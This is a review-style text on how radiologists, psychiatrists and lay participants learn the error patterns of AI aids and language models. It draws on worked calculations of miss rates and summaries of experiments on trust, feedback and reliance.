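A radiologist's reading is also not fully independent once she has seen the AI's output. *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* (2025) cites work by Bernstein and colleagues in which radiologists made more false-positive calls when the AI gave them incorrect results. A radiologist who partly accepts a false alarm will remember the AI as right.

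A colleague's report can correct this, but only if it reaches the person who needs it. At the Singapore clinic, a radiologist eventually reported every film, which is better feedback than most users get. Films that the AI had flagged went to a radiologist the same day. If the AI had sorted a film as normal, the doctor could send the patient home before the radiologist's report arrived, which happened by the next day. Another doctor then checked that report and could recall the patient. The doctor who had seen the patient therefore learned of a false alarm quickly, while a miss was reported later and to a different doctor first.

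The doctors would have had few misses to learn from in any case. In validation, 91.3 per cent of the films that the tool classified as normal really were normal. If that share held in the clinic, about 15 of the 177 films it classified as normal over the ten weeks contained an abnormality. That is about one miss for every two of the 31 doctors at the clinic who had used the tool and were eligible for the study. One of these doctors estimated seeing perhaps two chest X-rays a day among 40-odd patients.

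Scans and biopsies give firmer answers, but they also create a problem researchers call selective feedback. The user learns the truth only about cases on which she acted in a certain way, so her rule about the system determines which cases she can learn from. If a radiologist follows the AI's mark and recalls the woman, the biopsy will show whether the mark was right, but if she dismisses the mark, she will find out only if a cancer appears later and somebody checks the old film.

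Hospitals could fill some of these gaps by pooling their records. At the time of the interviews with users of Veye Lung Nodules, hospitals did not share figures on the tool's false positives and misses with each other, partly because of rules on handling information. As a substitute, some radiologists could run the tool on the standard sets of scans they regularly used to test themselves.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much feedback matters when American students take advice from a language model. In the most informative of their four experiments, 420 students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and then received advice on five of them. On the first four, the adviser argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. Only some students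 saw the correct answer after each round. On the fifth, the adviser argued against an answer that the student had got right and felt sure of. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer.

| Form of advice | Feedback | Adviser right so far | Adviser wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
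| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

When the students received feedback, they relied on the adviser according to its record, which otherwise made no significant difference. The hints, which gave an answer without an argument, are closer to what a detection aid provides. They changed fewer minds, but the pattern was similar.

Some students noticed when a particular claim was wrong. In the first round of the two earlier experiments, before the adviser had any record, it won over 84 per cent of the students who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 57 per cent when it argued for a falsehood. But without feedback, students did not turn these single cases into a rule that changed what they did next. In one experiment without feedback, they said afterwards that the adviser with the perfect record had been wrong less often than the others, yet on the last question they had followed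 it no more than the adviser that had been wrong throughout (90 and 89 per cent).

Feedback also did little to help students work out why the adviser was wrong. The researchers had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. Students who had received feedback on a consistently wrong adviser rated its errors as frequent, but they rated honest mistakes and deliberate instruction as about equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale).

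The results from Jones and colleagues support the claim that experience without feedback can leave reliance unchanged. However, the sessions were short, the participants were students, and an adviser that is wrong four times out of four is much easier to find out than a clinical tool that is wrong one time in ten. The study also compared full feedback with none, and did not test the selective feedback that clinicians receive, where their own decisions determine which cases they get feedback on.

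### Why users learn false prompts sooner than misses

Some simple arithmetic shows how differently the two kinds of error build up. Take an imaginary radiologist who reads the mammograms of 5,000 women a year with a detection aid. She has looked at 40 prompts along the edge of the film and judged 38 of them harmless. To turn this into an estimate, one can start from a uniform prior, which treats every possible share of harmless edge prompts, from none to all, as equally likely beforehand. After $h$ harmless prompts out of $n$, the estimate for the next one is

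$$\frac{h+1}{n+2} = \frac{39}{42} \approx 0.93.$$

The true share has a 95 per cent chance of lying between about 83 and 98 per cent, so her rule is already fairly precise. She also learned it quickly. If the aid places two prompts on each woman's films and one prompt in ten falls at the edge, she will see 40 edge prompts in the films of 200 women, which is about two weeks' work.

The estimate measures the share of edge prompts that she judges harmless, so it includes any cancers she wrongly dismissed. She also needs to compare edge prompts with other prompts. With an aid like the ImageChecker, nearly every prompt in a screening clinic is false, so edge prompts may be no safer than the rest. She has learned that the aid often marks the edge and that the mark will probably turn out to be nothing. This saves her some puzzlement but does not justify skipping the mark. If one edge prompt in 200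 lies on a cancer, the chance that 40 such prompts include none is $0.995^{40}$, or 82 per cent, so she would most likely have seen nothing to warn her.

Misses build up far more slowly. If eight in every 1,000 women have cancer, her 5,000 women in a year include 40 with cancer. An aid that misses 10 per cent of cancers will miss about four of them, but by chance alone this number would vary between one and seven in most years. She could easily think the aid had improved or got worse when it had not changed.

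Suppose instead that she goes through the whole year without seeing a miss. The highest miss rate still compatible with this, at the usual 95 per cent level, is the rate $m$ for which 40 cancers in a row without a miss would have a probability of 5 per cent:

$$(1-m)^{40} = 0.05, \qquad m \approx 0.07.$$

An aid that marks all 40 cancers in a year could therefore still have a miss rate as high as 7 per cent, or one in 14. Learning a rule about a particular kind of cancer takes even longer. If ten of the 40 cancers appeared as masses and the aid marked them all, its miss rate for masses could still be as high as 26 per cent.

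The radiologist can therefore have a precise rule about edge prompts after two weeks but only a vague idea of the aid's misses after a year. She may not notice the difference, since both beliefs seem to her to be based on a lot of experience.

### Errors that the user and the system share

The calculation for misses assumed that she learns about all 40 cancers, but she learns first about the ones she finds. These are not a fair sample if she and the aid tend to miss the same cancers. Suppose the aid misses 10 per cent of cancers, and she misses 20 per cent overall but 60 per cent of those the aid misses. The ImageChecker trial measured a similar overlap. For 1,000 cancers, the figures are as follows.

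| | Reader finds | Reader misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid marks the cancer | 760 | 140 | 900 |
| Aid misses the cancer | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Of the 800 cancers she finds, the aid missed 40, so judging by her own cases, she would put its miss rate at 5 per cent, half the true rate. The overlap between her misses and the aid's causes the whole error. If she had missed 20 per cent of cancers whether or not the aid marked them, she would have found 80 of the 100 it missed, and 80 out of 800 is the correct 10 per cent. In a year with 40 cancers, she would see one or two of the aid's four misses, compared with about three without the overlap.

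Looking only at the cancers that turn up later produces the opposite mistake. If all 200 cancers she missed were eventually found, a review of them would show that the aid had missed 60, or 30 per cent. A department that reviewed only these cancers would estimate a miss rate six times hers, though both would have counted correctly. Getting the true rate requires combining the two groups in the right proportion.

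A second reader helps if he catches some of the cancers she misses. If he found half of the 200 she missed, including half of the 60 that the aid also missed, the two readers together would know of 900 cancers. The aid would have missed 70 of these, so its apparent miss rate would rise to 7.8 per cent. He would add less if he had the same training and tended to miss the same cancers as she does.

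Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, set out the general theory behind this and tested it in the laboratory. When nobody reveals the right answer, a person can still count how often an adviser agrees with her. If she is right with probability $a$, the adviser is right with probability $b$, and their errors are independent, they will agree on a two-choice question with probability

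$$ab + (1-a)(1-b).$$

A person who is right 70 per cent of the time will agree with an adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time on 62 per cent of questions, and with a perfect adviser on only 70 per cent. If she judges accuracy by agreement, she will underrate a good adviser but still rank better advisers above worse ones, as long as she does better than chance herself. This ranking can fail when she and the adviser share errors, because each shared error looks to her like a correct answer.

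In the experiment that tested this, 46 volunteers judged which of two boxes, shown for a fraction of a second, contained more dots. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that people got about 70 per cent right. After each answer, the volunteers heard one of four recorded advisers and could then change their answer. Two of the advisers were right about 80 per cent of the time and two about 60 per cent. In each pair, one agreed with the volunteer about 80 per cent of the time and the other about 60 per cent. To make an adviser who was often wrong but often agreed, the researchers had it agree with about five in six of the volunteer's wrong answers.

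Half of the volunteers heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. They rated advisers as more trustworthy for being accurate and for agreeing with them, and accuracy had the larger effect. The other half received no feedback on single answers, and their ratings depended only on agreement, not on accuracy. As a result, they placed undeserved trust in advisers who shared their mistakes. The table above suggests that a radiologist would make the same error with her detection aid.

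The volunteers' behaviour reflected the advisers' accuracy slightly better than their ratings did. Even without feedback, accurate advisers had a little more influence on their final answers, although agreement mattered more. Pescetelli and Yeung explain this by confidence. A person who is sure of her answer can take disagreement as a sign that the adviser is wrong, but she should give it less weight when she is guessing. In an earlier experiment, the advisers' errors were independent of the volunteers' own, and people without feedback told good advisers from bad about as well as people with it. Some of the differences within the smaller groups, however, fell just short of statistical significance.

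Counting dots is very different from reading mammograms, and the volunteers met each adviser about a hundred times in one session. The reasoning about confidence still partly applies. A radiologist learns more about an aid when it fails to mark a cancer that is obvious to her than when it fails to mark a faint shadow she is unsure about. But confidence cannot help her with a cancer she never noticed. With the figures in the table, she and the aid would both miss two or three cancers in a year of 5,000 women. She would have felt as sure about those films as about the thousands she correctly passed as normal.

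## Which error patterns people can learn

A radiologist would find some of a detection aid's errors easier to learn than others, even if she found out the correct diagnosis in every case. She might work out the rule after a handful of misses if the aid missed only masses in dense breast tissue. If it missed a few cancers of every kind, she would know that it sometimes failed but could not predict when.

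Bansal and colleagues tested this with an invented AI system whose errors they could control. They define the error boundary as a function that takes a case and the system's output for it, and returns "true" if the output is correct and "false" if it is wrong. The decision boundary, by contrast, separates the cases that the system labels differently, such as cancer and normal. The user's mental model is another function, which guesses whether the system is right from the features she can see. These may differ from the features the system uses. For example, a doctor may know that a patient has stopped taking her tablets when this is not in the medical record, while the system may use test results that the doctor has not looked at.

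### Parsimony, stochasticity and dimensionality

An error pattern is more parsimonious when a simpler rule describes it. Bansal and colleagues write these rules as conditions joined by "and", with alternatives joined by "or". If a system fails for older patients with high blood pressure, the rule has two conditions. If it also fails for younger patients with low blood pressure, the rule needs a second pair of conditions and is less parsimonious.

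Stochasticity is the degree to which the errors depart from the rule $f$. Two probabilities describe it: the chance of an error when the rule applies, $P(\text{err} \mid f)$, and the chance when it does not, $P(\text{err} \mid \neg f)$. In a system with no stochasticity, these are 1 and 0, so the system always fails when the rule applies and never fails otherwise.

Dimensionality is the number of features that describe a case. More features allow more possible rules. If every feature has two values, such as large or small, three features allow 12 rules with two conditions each, and seven allow 84.

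A detection aid for mammograms could vary in the same ways.

| Property | Easier to learn | Harder to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Parsimony | The aid misses masses in dense tissue | It misses masses in dense tissue and calcifications near the chest wall |
| Stochasticity | It misses every mass in dense tissue and nothing else | It misses most masses in dense tissue and a few cancers of every other kind |
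| Dimensionality | Cases differ only in type of finding, tissue density and position | Cases also differ in size of finding, the woman's age and the X-ray machine |

A program's errors can look random to a user even if it always gives the same output for the same image. According to Bansal and colleagues, this can happen because developers keep a model simple and accept some errors near its decision boundary, because the outcome is partly unpredictable, or because the user cannot see the features that separate one case from another. The PROMAM reader had the third problem when the program marked an area where she could see no cluster of calcium.

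### A game with a fallible assistant

The experiments used a computer game set on an assembly line. Players saw one object at a time and had to decide whether it was defective. An AI assistant called Marvin recommended an answer, which the player could accept or override by pressing a "compute" button that always gave the right answer. The game assigned the true answers at random, so players could learn which situations Marvin got wrong but not how to judge the objects themselves.

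Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. Bansal (2021), in *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*, his doctoral thesis, adds that players labelled 100 objects and that Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time, which the players knew. A player who accepted everything would therefore average

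$$0.8 \times 4 - 0.2 \times 16 = 0 \text{ cents},$$

the same as a player who always pressed the button. One who knew exactly when Marvin was wrong would earn $3.20. It was worth accepting a recommendation only if the chance that it was right was above 80 per cent.

Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers per condition through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers got feedback after every choice, and on average their choices came closer to a perfect player's as the game went on.

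One worker learned Marvin's errors unevenly. Marvin was wrong about small circles of either colour. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker began to override Marvin on small red circles, then on all red circles, including large ones. Small blue circles surprised her, and she learned to override Marvin on those too, but then she accepted a wrong answer on another small red circle. She began to treat all small circles alike only after that. Most of her mistakes came before about the 45th object.

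Over the last 50 objects, workers earned more when Marvin's errors followed a simpler rule, with one pair of conditions rather than two. A perfect player could expect to earn about $1.60 over those objects. Workers generally earned less when the objects had more visible features. To make sure no single colour or shape explained the results, the researchers gave different workers rules of the same form but with different features.

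But a longer rule was not always harder to learn. With the number of features fixed, workers earned more as the researchers added conditions to a single "and" rule. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors becoming more specific. If objects have three features and the rule mentions all three, Marvin is wrong about just one kind of object, which a player can remember. A radiologist might likewise find it easier to remember one specific false alarm, such as a mark on a certain surgical clip left in the breast, than a broad category.

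Random errors mattered more when they could happen anywhere. The researchers compared four experimental conditions with three visible features and a rule with two conditions.

| Errors when the rule applied | Errors when it did not | Workers making the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Rose towards 100% |
| 85% | 0% | Rose towards 100% |
| 70% | 0% | Rose towards 100%, but with more distrust of correct answers |
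| 85% | 15% | Stayed close to 50% |

In the third condition, fewer than half of the workers trusted Marvin in some of the rounds when it was right. Some of this caution was sensible, because when the rule applied, Marvin was right only 30 per cent of the time, below the 80 per cent needed to make accepting worthwhile.

In the last condition, a worker who knew and followed the rule would have chosen correctly at least 85 per cent of the time, so the workers did poorly. But they also had less reason to learn. When the rule did not apply, accepting Marvin's answer earned an average of only 1 cent, compared with 4 cents in the other conditions. The thesis compares workers' scores with the best possible score in each condition, which corrects for the lower maximum but not for the weaker incentive. By this measure, the drop was still much larger when errors could fall on both sides of the rule.

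Bansal also asked some workers to describe when they thought Marvin was wrong. The researchers graded these descriptions without looking at the scores. Workers with a correct description earned the most, those with a partly correct one earned less, and those who were unsure or wrong earned the least. This supports the assumption that players used a rule they could put into words, rather than just a feeling about certain objects.

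To exclude people who were not trying, the researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter of workers in each condition, which left about 19 in each. This probably made learning look easier than it was, because it will also have removed some workers who tried hard and never found the rule.

Few studies have followed up on these comparisons. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI error. In *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) use a simulated drone task to examine why misses and false alarms affect users' behaviour differently. Earlier studies had found this difference, but it was unclear whether it arose because one kind of error is easier to notice or because the two affect trust differently.

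### Estimating an AI teammate's strengths

Players of the Marvin game revealed their beliefs mainly through their choices, but Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans’ Mental Models of AI*, asked people directly for their estimates. 203 Mechanical Turk workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions, four sets each on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they guessed how many questions they and a teammate had each got right. The teammate was either another person or an AI system, and the researchers chose people and systems with similar scores on each topic. Two-thirds of the workers then saw both true scores.

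Kelly and colleagues analysed the guesses with item response theory, which test designers use to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In its basic form, the score $x_{ij}$ of person $i$ on question set $j$ depends on the person's ability $a_i$ minus the set's difficulty $d_j$:

$$x_{ij} = f(a_i - d_j).$$

Here, $f$ turns the difference into a score between 0 and 12, with some random variation. The researchers used the same equation for what participants believed about their teammate:

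$$x^{o}_{ij} = f(a^{o}_{i} - d^{o}_{j}).$$

Now $x^{o}_{ij}$ is participant $i$'s guess at the teammate's score, $a^{o}_{i}$ is how able she thinks the teammate is, and $d^{o}_{j}$ is how hard she thinks the set is for it. The researchers couldn't observe the last two values, so they estimated them from the pattern of guesses.

The researchers then tested whether people think of an AI system as having one ability or several. One version of the model gave the AI a single perceived ability, and another gave it four, one for each topic. The researchers used each version to predict participants' guesses for the last four sets. The single-ability version typically gave the actual guess a probability of about 16 per cent, and the four-ability version about 18 per cent. Picking one of the 13 possible scores at random would give 8 per cent. Participants had therefore learned something about the AI's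 strengths and weaknesses, but modelling four abilities instead of one improved the predictions only slightly.

Participants who saw no scores guessed that the AI had beaten them by 3.0 points out of 12 on average, compared with 0.8 points for a human teammate. Those who saw the scores adjusted quickly over the first four to six sets, then slowly. Even after 16 sets, they rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above equally accurate people.

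Participants were also slow to learn which topics the AI was bad at. After the first round with a less accurate AI system, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including maths and video games, where they had already been underestimating it. By the last round, their estimates differed by topic but remained too close to the AI's overall average. They expected an AI system that was good at one topic to be good at the others, much more than they expected this of a person with a similar pattern of scores.

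This complicates the results from the Marvin game. The topic was a single, obvious feature, and participants saw the AI's score on each topic four times, yet their estimates did not match its results. One difference is that they got only a total for each set of 12 questions, whereas Marvin's players got feedback on each answer. A radiologist who made the same mistake would, after seeing her detection aid miss several masses, start to doubt its marks on calcifications, where it was doing well.

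### Language models

Users of a detection aid can often connect its errors with something visible, such as the edge of the film. Language models' errors are harder to sort in this way. Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026), in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, call these systems' abilities "jagged" because the systems do some tasks better than people and fail unexpectedly at others. They argue that users' existing mental models come from predictable machines and human colleagues, and fit neither the strengths nor the failures.

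In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people generalise from a single answer. They asked people online to estimate the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and let them change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

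For most pairs of questions chosen at random, people did not change their estimate at all. When they did, the changes followed fairly regular patterns. The researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to predict which pairs would change people's minds. Given one pair that did and one that did not, it correctly identified which was which 81 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a method that used only whether the first answer was correct. Wrong answers had more influence than correct ones. BERT predicted that people would revise their estimate after 46 per cent of wrong answers and 32 per cent of correct ones. A mistake on an easy question could also make people doubt the model on a hard one.

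This reasoning would often work for a person, but it did not always work for language models. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly tracked which positions three football players held after swapping places, then failed on an almost identical question. It also worked out an economic quantity correctly but got a basic sum wrong. In each case, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

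A better model can lead to worse results if people misjudge where it fails. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model do well on multivariable calculus may also give it single-variable problems, which it gets wrong, whereas she would use the first model only for arithmetic.

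To test real models, the researchers scored how well people's estimated beliefs matched the models' actual answers. A score of 1 would mean complete confidence in every correct answer and none in any wrong one. The table shows three of the eight models. Each row is for a user who relies on the model only if her confidence in it is at least the level shown, and the model's wrong answers count more at higher levels.

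| Confidence required | Alpaca 7B | Llama-2 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable model, had the best score when the user required only 50 per cent confidence, but the worst when the user required 99 per cent. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. However, the eight scores at 99 per cent lay between 0.379 and 0.392, so GPT-4 was only slightly worse than the rest. Nearly the whole score at this level comes from questions that the model got wrong, so a score of about 0.38 means that people would, on average, still have given the model a chance of more than 60 per cent of answering those questions correctly. BERT estimated people's beliefs, and the people in the survey saw only one answer before revising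 their estimate. A regular user sees hundreds of answers and may do better.

Another possible clue is how confident an answer sounds. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the probability the model assigned to them. The 301 participants saw a question and the model's explanation of its answer, but not that probability. They tended to overestimate the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than they would have been using the model's probabilities. Both the overestimation and this gap shrank when the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's confidence.

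The researchers chose questions across the range of model confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63 per cent right. People used to a more reliable system could easily have expected too much of them. The result for length is harder to explain this way, and it suggests that users can learn to trust a feature unrelated to accuracy.

Even a model's own confidence may not be a good guide to whether its answer is right. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) reports that larger models were better calibrated overall but still overconfident on open-ended questions, while smaller models often assigned high confidence to wrong answers. Calibration also varied considerably between models, so a user who has learned how far to trust one model's confidence cannot safely trust another's to the same degree.

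Knowing how a language model works does not necessarily help users find its mistakes either. In *From Use to Oversight*, 48 people wrote cover letters with an assistant that occasionally suggested ungrammatical text. Beforehand, researchers told some of them what the assistant did and others how it worked. Those told how it worked understood the assistant better but left more grammatical errors in their letters. They also found it more usable, so perhaps they checked it less.

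The models that Vafa and Steyvers tested are out of date, and newer ones fail on different questions. If the newer models make fewer errors, users will have fewer to learn from, but those errors won't necessarily be harder to predict.

### Psychiatrists and an AI scribe

An AI scribe records a consultation and uses a language model to draft the clinical note. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight psychiatrists in Dubai as a group, just after their first use of a scribe, in consultations with actors playing patients. The discussion therefore shows what clinicians notice at first, not what they learn over months of use.

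Because the scribe relied on sound, one psychiatrist had already begun to describe what she saw, telling a patient, "I can see that you're fidgeting". The scribe cannot record a visible sign that nobody mentions, which is a simple rule with almost no exceptions. She could work it out from knowing that the scribe had a microphone and no camera, without first seeing repeated errors.

Invented content is harder to predict. The scribe described one patient's affect, the emotion a person outwardly shows, as "euphoric" when it was not. A psychiatrist cannot tell from this one error whether the scribe has trouble with affect, has trouble with this kind of patient, or made a mistake that fits no pattern. She might decide to check everything in the note that depends on seeing the patient, which would be a useful rule if the scribe's errors were concentrated there.

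Some errors may not look like errors, because the same phrase can be correct in one note and misleading in another. A psychiatrist who had asked a patient, "could you hear any voices", was pleased to read in the note that the patient had "denied auditory hallucinations". Bokhari and colleagues warn that such wording can suggest that a clinician explicitly assessed a symptom when she did not.

Bokhari and colleagues cite an evaluation of nearly 13,000 sentences, in which language models invented content in about 1.5 per cent of sentences and left something out in about 3.5 per cent. If inventions were spread at random, a note of 40 sentences would have a 45 per cent chance of containing at least one. A psychiatrist would see errors often enough to know they happen, but would still have to read every sentence to find them. This resembles the condition in the Marvin game where errors could occur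 anywhere and workers hardly improved.

Unlike a mammogram reader, she can check the note against her own memory of the conversation. The scribe's template also marked undiscussed topics, such as a patient's forensic history, as not assessed. This made some gaps in the consultation visible, but not the mistakes in the note.

### From the laboratory to the clinic

Most of the people in these experiments were lay volunteers doing artificial tasks. The effects of parsimony and stochasticity should still apply to clinicians, because a complicated rule has more alternatives to rule out and random errors make each case less informative, whoever is learning. The radiologists who used Veye Lung Nodules described its errors in simple anatomical terms, such as marks on blood vessels, which fits the effect of parsimony. But people can only report rules in interviews that they can put into words, so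 the interviews would not show how many patterns those radiologists had failed to learn.

Dimensionality may matter less to experts. A lay person might have to describe a pleural plaque by its position, shape and brightness, while a radiologist recognises it as one thing. She therefore has fewer rules to consider, if the program's errors follow medical categories. When they don't, her training can mislead her, as it did the PROMAM readers who thought the program checked for asymmetry.

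The tendency to credit AI with one general ability is less certain to carry over. A radiologist knows that a detection aid does a single job, and she may already distinguish between types of finding. A doctor who uses a general language model for letters, summaries and questions about drugs is more like the trivia players.

Laboratory studies are a poor guide to how quickly clinicians learn what an AI system misses. Marvin's players saw about 20 errors in 100 objects and found out immediately whenever they had accepted one. A radiologist who sees four misses a year from her detection aid would need five years to see 20. By then, she might have forgotten the first ones, and the vendor might have updated the software. The game is a better model of how she learns about the aid's false prompts.

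The stakes also affect how reliable a rule must be before a user should act on it. In the game, a player lost four times as much by accepting a wrong answer as she gained by accepting a right one, so a rule that was right 90 per cent of the time was reliable enough to use. If missing a cancer is 99 times as bad as checking a harmless mark, a radiologist should skip the mark only if she is more than 99 per cent sure that it is harmless. She may therefore learn a real pattern but not be sure enough of it to act on it.

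The game also gave players a perfect alternative whenever they doubted Marvin. Bansal notes that users who can quickly check a recommendation themselves may not need a model of the system's errors. A psychiatrist reading a note straight after a consultation can sometimes do this, but a mammogram reader often cannot. In the ImageChecker trial, readers tended to miss the same cancers as the tool. Even if they had known exactly which kinds of cancer it missed, they would still have had to find those cancers themselves.

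## How experience of errors raises and lowers trust

A radiologist who learns that her detection aid misses masses can trust it less for masses or trust it less for everything. If the aid still finds nearly every calcification, she should trust it less only for masses, because trusting it less for calcifications too would deprive her of useful help. People often do some of both, as the trivia players did with a weak AI teammate.

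Her informal model affects which change she makes. If she already has a rule that the aid misses masses, another missed mass fits the rule, so she has no reason to trust its other marks less. Without such a rule, she can only treat the miss as evidence against the aid as a whole. An error she can predict may therefore reduce her trust in the system less than one she can't.

### An illustrative rule

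A simple rule can show both changes. Let $T_k$ be the user's trust in the system for cases of kind $k$, expressed as the chance she gives it of being right, from 0 to 1. When she learns that the system was right about such a case, her trust rises:

$$T_k \rightarrow T_k + a(1 - T_k).$$

When she learns that it was wrong, her trust falls:

$$T_k \rightarrow T_k - bT_k.$$

Here, $a$ sets the size of the step after a success and $b$ the size of the step after an error, with $b$ larger than $a$. For other kinds of case she uses $sa$ and $sb$ instead, where $s$ sets how much of each step carries over. If $s$ is 0, she keeps the kinds separate, and if $s$ is 1, every case counts equally for all of them.

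This rule is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any experiment. The table follows a radiologist with $a = 0.05$, $b = 0.25$ and $s = 0.5$ through five cases.

| Case | Trust for masses | Trust for calcifications |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 1. Aid right about a mass | 81.0% | 80.5% |
| 2. Aid wrong about a mass | 60.8% | 70.4% |
| 3. Aid right about a mass | 62.7% | 71.2% |
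| 4. Aid right about a calcification | 63.6% | 72.6% |
| 5. Aid right about a calcification | 64.6% | 74.0% |

The single error lowers her trust in the aid by 20 points for masses and by 10 points for calcifications, where it has made no mistake. The aid would have to be right about 15 masses in a row to bring her trust in it for masses back to 81 per cent.

An error can move trust further than a success without the user being unfair to the system. With $a$ and $b$ both at 0.05, a success at 80 per cent trust adds one point and an error takes away four. That is sensible, because a system that is usually right should surprise her more when it is wrong, and over many cases her trust would settle around its true accuracy. When $b$ is larger than $a$, it settles lower. For a system that is right with probability $p$ on every kind of case, the average level is

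$$T^* = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

Given the numbers in the table, a user would end up believing that a system that is right 90 per cent of the time has only a 64 per cent chance of being right, no matter how many cases she saw.

This assumes that she learns about every error. If she heard about every success but only half of the errors, the system would seem right 95 per cent of the time, and her trust would settle at about 78 per cent. Her harsh reaction to the errors she knows about would partly make up for the ones she never hears about.

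### Confident errors in a betting game

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, used a betting game to track how trust changed from one round to the next. Online participants played 60 rounds. In each, they saw a question, an AI system's answer and the system's confidence in that answer as a percentage. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned whether they were correct. The researchers simulated the AI, and they invented the questions so that nobody could look up the answers.

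In normal rounds, the AI was right 70 per cent of the time. Its confidence was between 45 and 85 per cent when it was right, and between 20 and 55 per cent when it was wrong. A participant who learned this pattern could judge about 91 per cent of the answers correctly. The control group, which saw only normal rounds, judged 89 per cent correctly.

A second group saw ten normal rounds, then five in which the AI was wrong but 70 to 100 per cent confident, then 45 more normal rounds. They bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 in the control group, and judged only 78 per cent of the answers correctly. They bet 1.4 cents less after the confident errors than before them. A third group saw the AI give five correct answers in a row with very low confidence. This lowered bets less, but it reduced earnings almost as much. After the fifteenth round, the control group earned 5.2 cents a round, the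 third group 4.2 and the second group 4.0.

The researchers then varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Change in bet (cents) | Average bet, to round 40 / after | Correct judgements, to round 40 / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.6 / 6.8 | 92% / 92% |
| 1 | −0.5 | 6.2 / 6.4 | 87% / 88% |
| 3 | −0.8 | 5.9 / 5.9 | 84% / 82% |
| 5 | −1.4 | 5.4 / 5.3 | 86% / 90% |
| 7 | −1.2 | 5.5 / 5.5 | 80% / 86% |
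| 9 | −0.9 | 5.6 / 5.8 | 72% / 84% |

The drop in bets after a single error could be chance (p = 0.24), but bets were clearly lower after three errors. More than five errors did not lower them any further. By the end, participants who had seen five confident errors judged the answers almost as well as the control group, yet they still bet 1.5 cents less. This caution cost them money, because a correct bet won as much as a wrong one lost, so anyone who was right 90 per cent of the time should have bet the full 10 cents every time.

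Under the illustrative rule with $a = 0.05$, 45 good rounds would restore about 90 per cent of the lost trust, but the real bets hardly recovered. Participants may have concluded that the AI occasionally goes badly wrong, and nobody had told them that the bad period was over. But "lasting" here means about five minutes, because an average session took 6.7 minutes. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses might soften the reaction.

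The bets also measure how sure participants were that they could tell right answers from wrong ones, which is narrower than trust in the AI's answers. A participant who was certain that an answer was wrong could bet 10 cents on that too. Lower bets therefore mean that people had become less sure of their judgment, probably because they no longer relied on the confidence figure.

In a further experiment, the researchers mixed trivia with maths questions and put the confident errors in only one of the two types. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected type and by more than half as much, 0.53 cents, on the other. Both drops were statistically significant. Participants distinguished between the types, but not enough, even though the game labelled every question. Clinical cases seldom come with such a label, so a clinician may find it harder to limit her distrust to the kinds of case where the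 AI makes confident errors.

### Radiographers who lost trust but still followed the AI

Bets measure what people do, whereas most studies of clinicians measure how much they say they trust a system. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) measured both in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, where "AI feedback" means the AI's output. Their participants never learned the correct diagnoses.

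In 2021, 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones judged online whether X-rays of arms and hands showed an abnormality such as a fracture. The study's AI had done well on its developers' test images but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations used. Each participant received three of the 21 at random. They first judged the images without the AI's help, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and finally its diagnosis and its confidence as a percentage.

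On a scale from 0 to 5, students' average trust rating fell from 4.1 at the start to 3.4 at the end, and qualified radiographers' fell from 3.9 to 3.2. Their decisions still moved towards the AI's output. The share of correct diagnoses rose from 49 per cent without the AI to 63 per cent with it when the AI was right, and fell from 62 to 58 per cent when it was wrong. That fall was larger among students (9.6 points) than among qualified radiographers (4.3 points).

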